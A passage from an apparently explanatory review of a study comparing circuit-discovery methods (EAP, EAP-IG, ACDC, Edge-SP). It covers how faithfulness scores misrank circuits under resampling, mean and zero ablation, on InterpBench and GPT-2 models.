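| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% | 7.2% | 10.8% | 29.5% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% | 2.5% | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% | 8.4% | 25.6% | 51.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% | 16.2% | 15.4% | 38.9% |

A score unrelated to quality would misrank about half of the untied pairs. Under mean ablation, faithfulness misranked 271 of the 435 pairs of EAP-IG's IOI circuits (62%), so the circuit with the lower score was more often the better one. Even under resampling, 23 of the 30 EAP-IG circuits scored as more faithful than the published IOI circuit but matched the model's answers less often.

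But the losses are usually small. For EAP-IG in the ordinary models, the average loss in a misranked pair was 1.1 percentage points under resampling and 1.5 under mean ablation. On IOI, one point is three answers out of 300. If two circuits are equally good, luck in the test prompts will often put one slightly ahead, and faithfulness will then "misrank" them about half the time. Some of the 24.4% is probably this kind of noise. Across all four methods, only 36 of the 5,316 pairs from ordinary models were misranked under resampling with a loss of at least five points.

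The circuit with the lower Q may also not be worse. KL divergence depends on all the probabilities, while Q depends only on the final answer, so a tiny change in a close decision can lower Q. Geng and colleagues found similar misranking rates on the ordinary models when they replaced KL divergence with the logit difference (16.4%) or the probability difference (17.6%). The misranking is therefore not peculiar to KL divergence, but all three measures can change without affecting the answer.

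The edited circuits provide stronger evidence, especially under zero ablation. On InterpBench task 93, 129 of 180 edited circuits scored as more faithful than the known circuit under zero ablation, despite having a lower Q. These included all 30 circuits with three quarters of their edges replaced, which matched the model's answers about 11% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the known circuit. On the same task, no edited circuits were misranked this way under mean ablation, and two were under resampling. InterpBench trains its models with activations taken from other inputs, so setting activations to zero may disrupt even the known circuit.

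Geng and colleagues think circuits are misranked because patching the edges outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, so a circuit can score well by being robust to those changes. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored the model's real activations on some excluded edges. In 96 pairs, at least one choice of edges reversed the ranking on both the validation and test prompts. In 60, restoring the inputs to about 5% of the receiving components was enough.

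The search tried up to 50 random choices per pair, so some reversals could be due to chance. A useful control, missing from the main results, would apply the same search to correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes the ranking wrong.

### What the study leaves uncounted

On every InterpBench task, EAP-IG's circuits had an average Q at least as high as the known circuit's. At least 25 of the 30 circuits in each task were distinct, so nearly all of them differed from the known one. Behaviour therefore does not identify the right circuit, even when the answer is known. Méloux and colleagues found the same in their XOR network.

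These circuits may differ mostly in edges that have little effect. On task 97, EAP-IG's 30 circuits all matched the model perfectly, whereas replacing a random 5% of the known edges lowered agreement to 75%. The 30 circuits therefore probably share the important edges. Geng and colleagues measure recovery by behaviour, not by shared edges, and acknowledge that a circuit can match the outputs without containing the mechanism. The correct circuit is known for each task, so counting the wrong and missing edges in the 1,200 InterpBench circuits would be a simple next step.

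### Whether results on built circuits carry over

The main objection to these test beds is that built circuits are cleaner than learned ones. A compiled network runs one program and has no backup heads, and its variables don't interfere with one another. So a method could succeed on compiled networks and still fail on GPT-2. The misranking rates under resampling fit this worry. Across all four methods, the rate was 8.7% on InterpBench and 18.0% on ordinary models. For EAP-IG alone, it was 2.5% on InterpBench and 24.4% on ordinary models.

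Ties exaggerate the contrast for EAP-IG, because all its circuits matched the model perfectly on several InterpBench tasks, and a tied pair can't count as misranked. The two groups also differ in tasks and models, so Geng and colleagues do not attribute the gap to the way InterpBench builds its networks.

A method that fails on a built circuit may still work on a messier network, because built networks aren't easier in every respect. EAP's circuits matched the model on only 26% of answers on task 97, compared with 90% on IOI in GPT-2 small. This weakens the argument that failure on built circuits is informative even if success is not, which holds that there is little reason to trust a method on a messy network if it misses edges in one with a single clean mechanism.

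The EAP failure is still useful because EAP-IG scored 100% on the same task with the same prompts. The likely cause is EAP's reliance on the gradient at the clean prompt, a weakness that can affect any network. Zero ablation failed on task 93, and it also misranked 53% of the edited greater-than pairs in GPT-2 small, with an average loss of 26 points. GPT-2 small was not built around a circuit, so the problem isn't specific to InterpBench's training.
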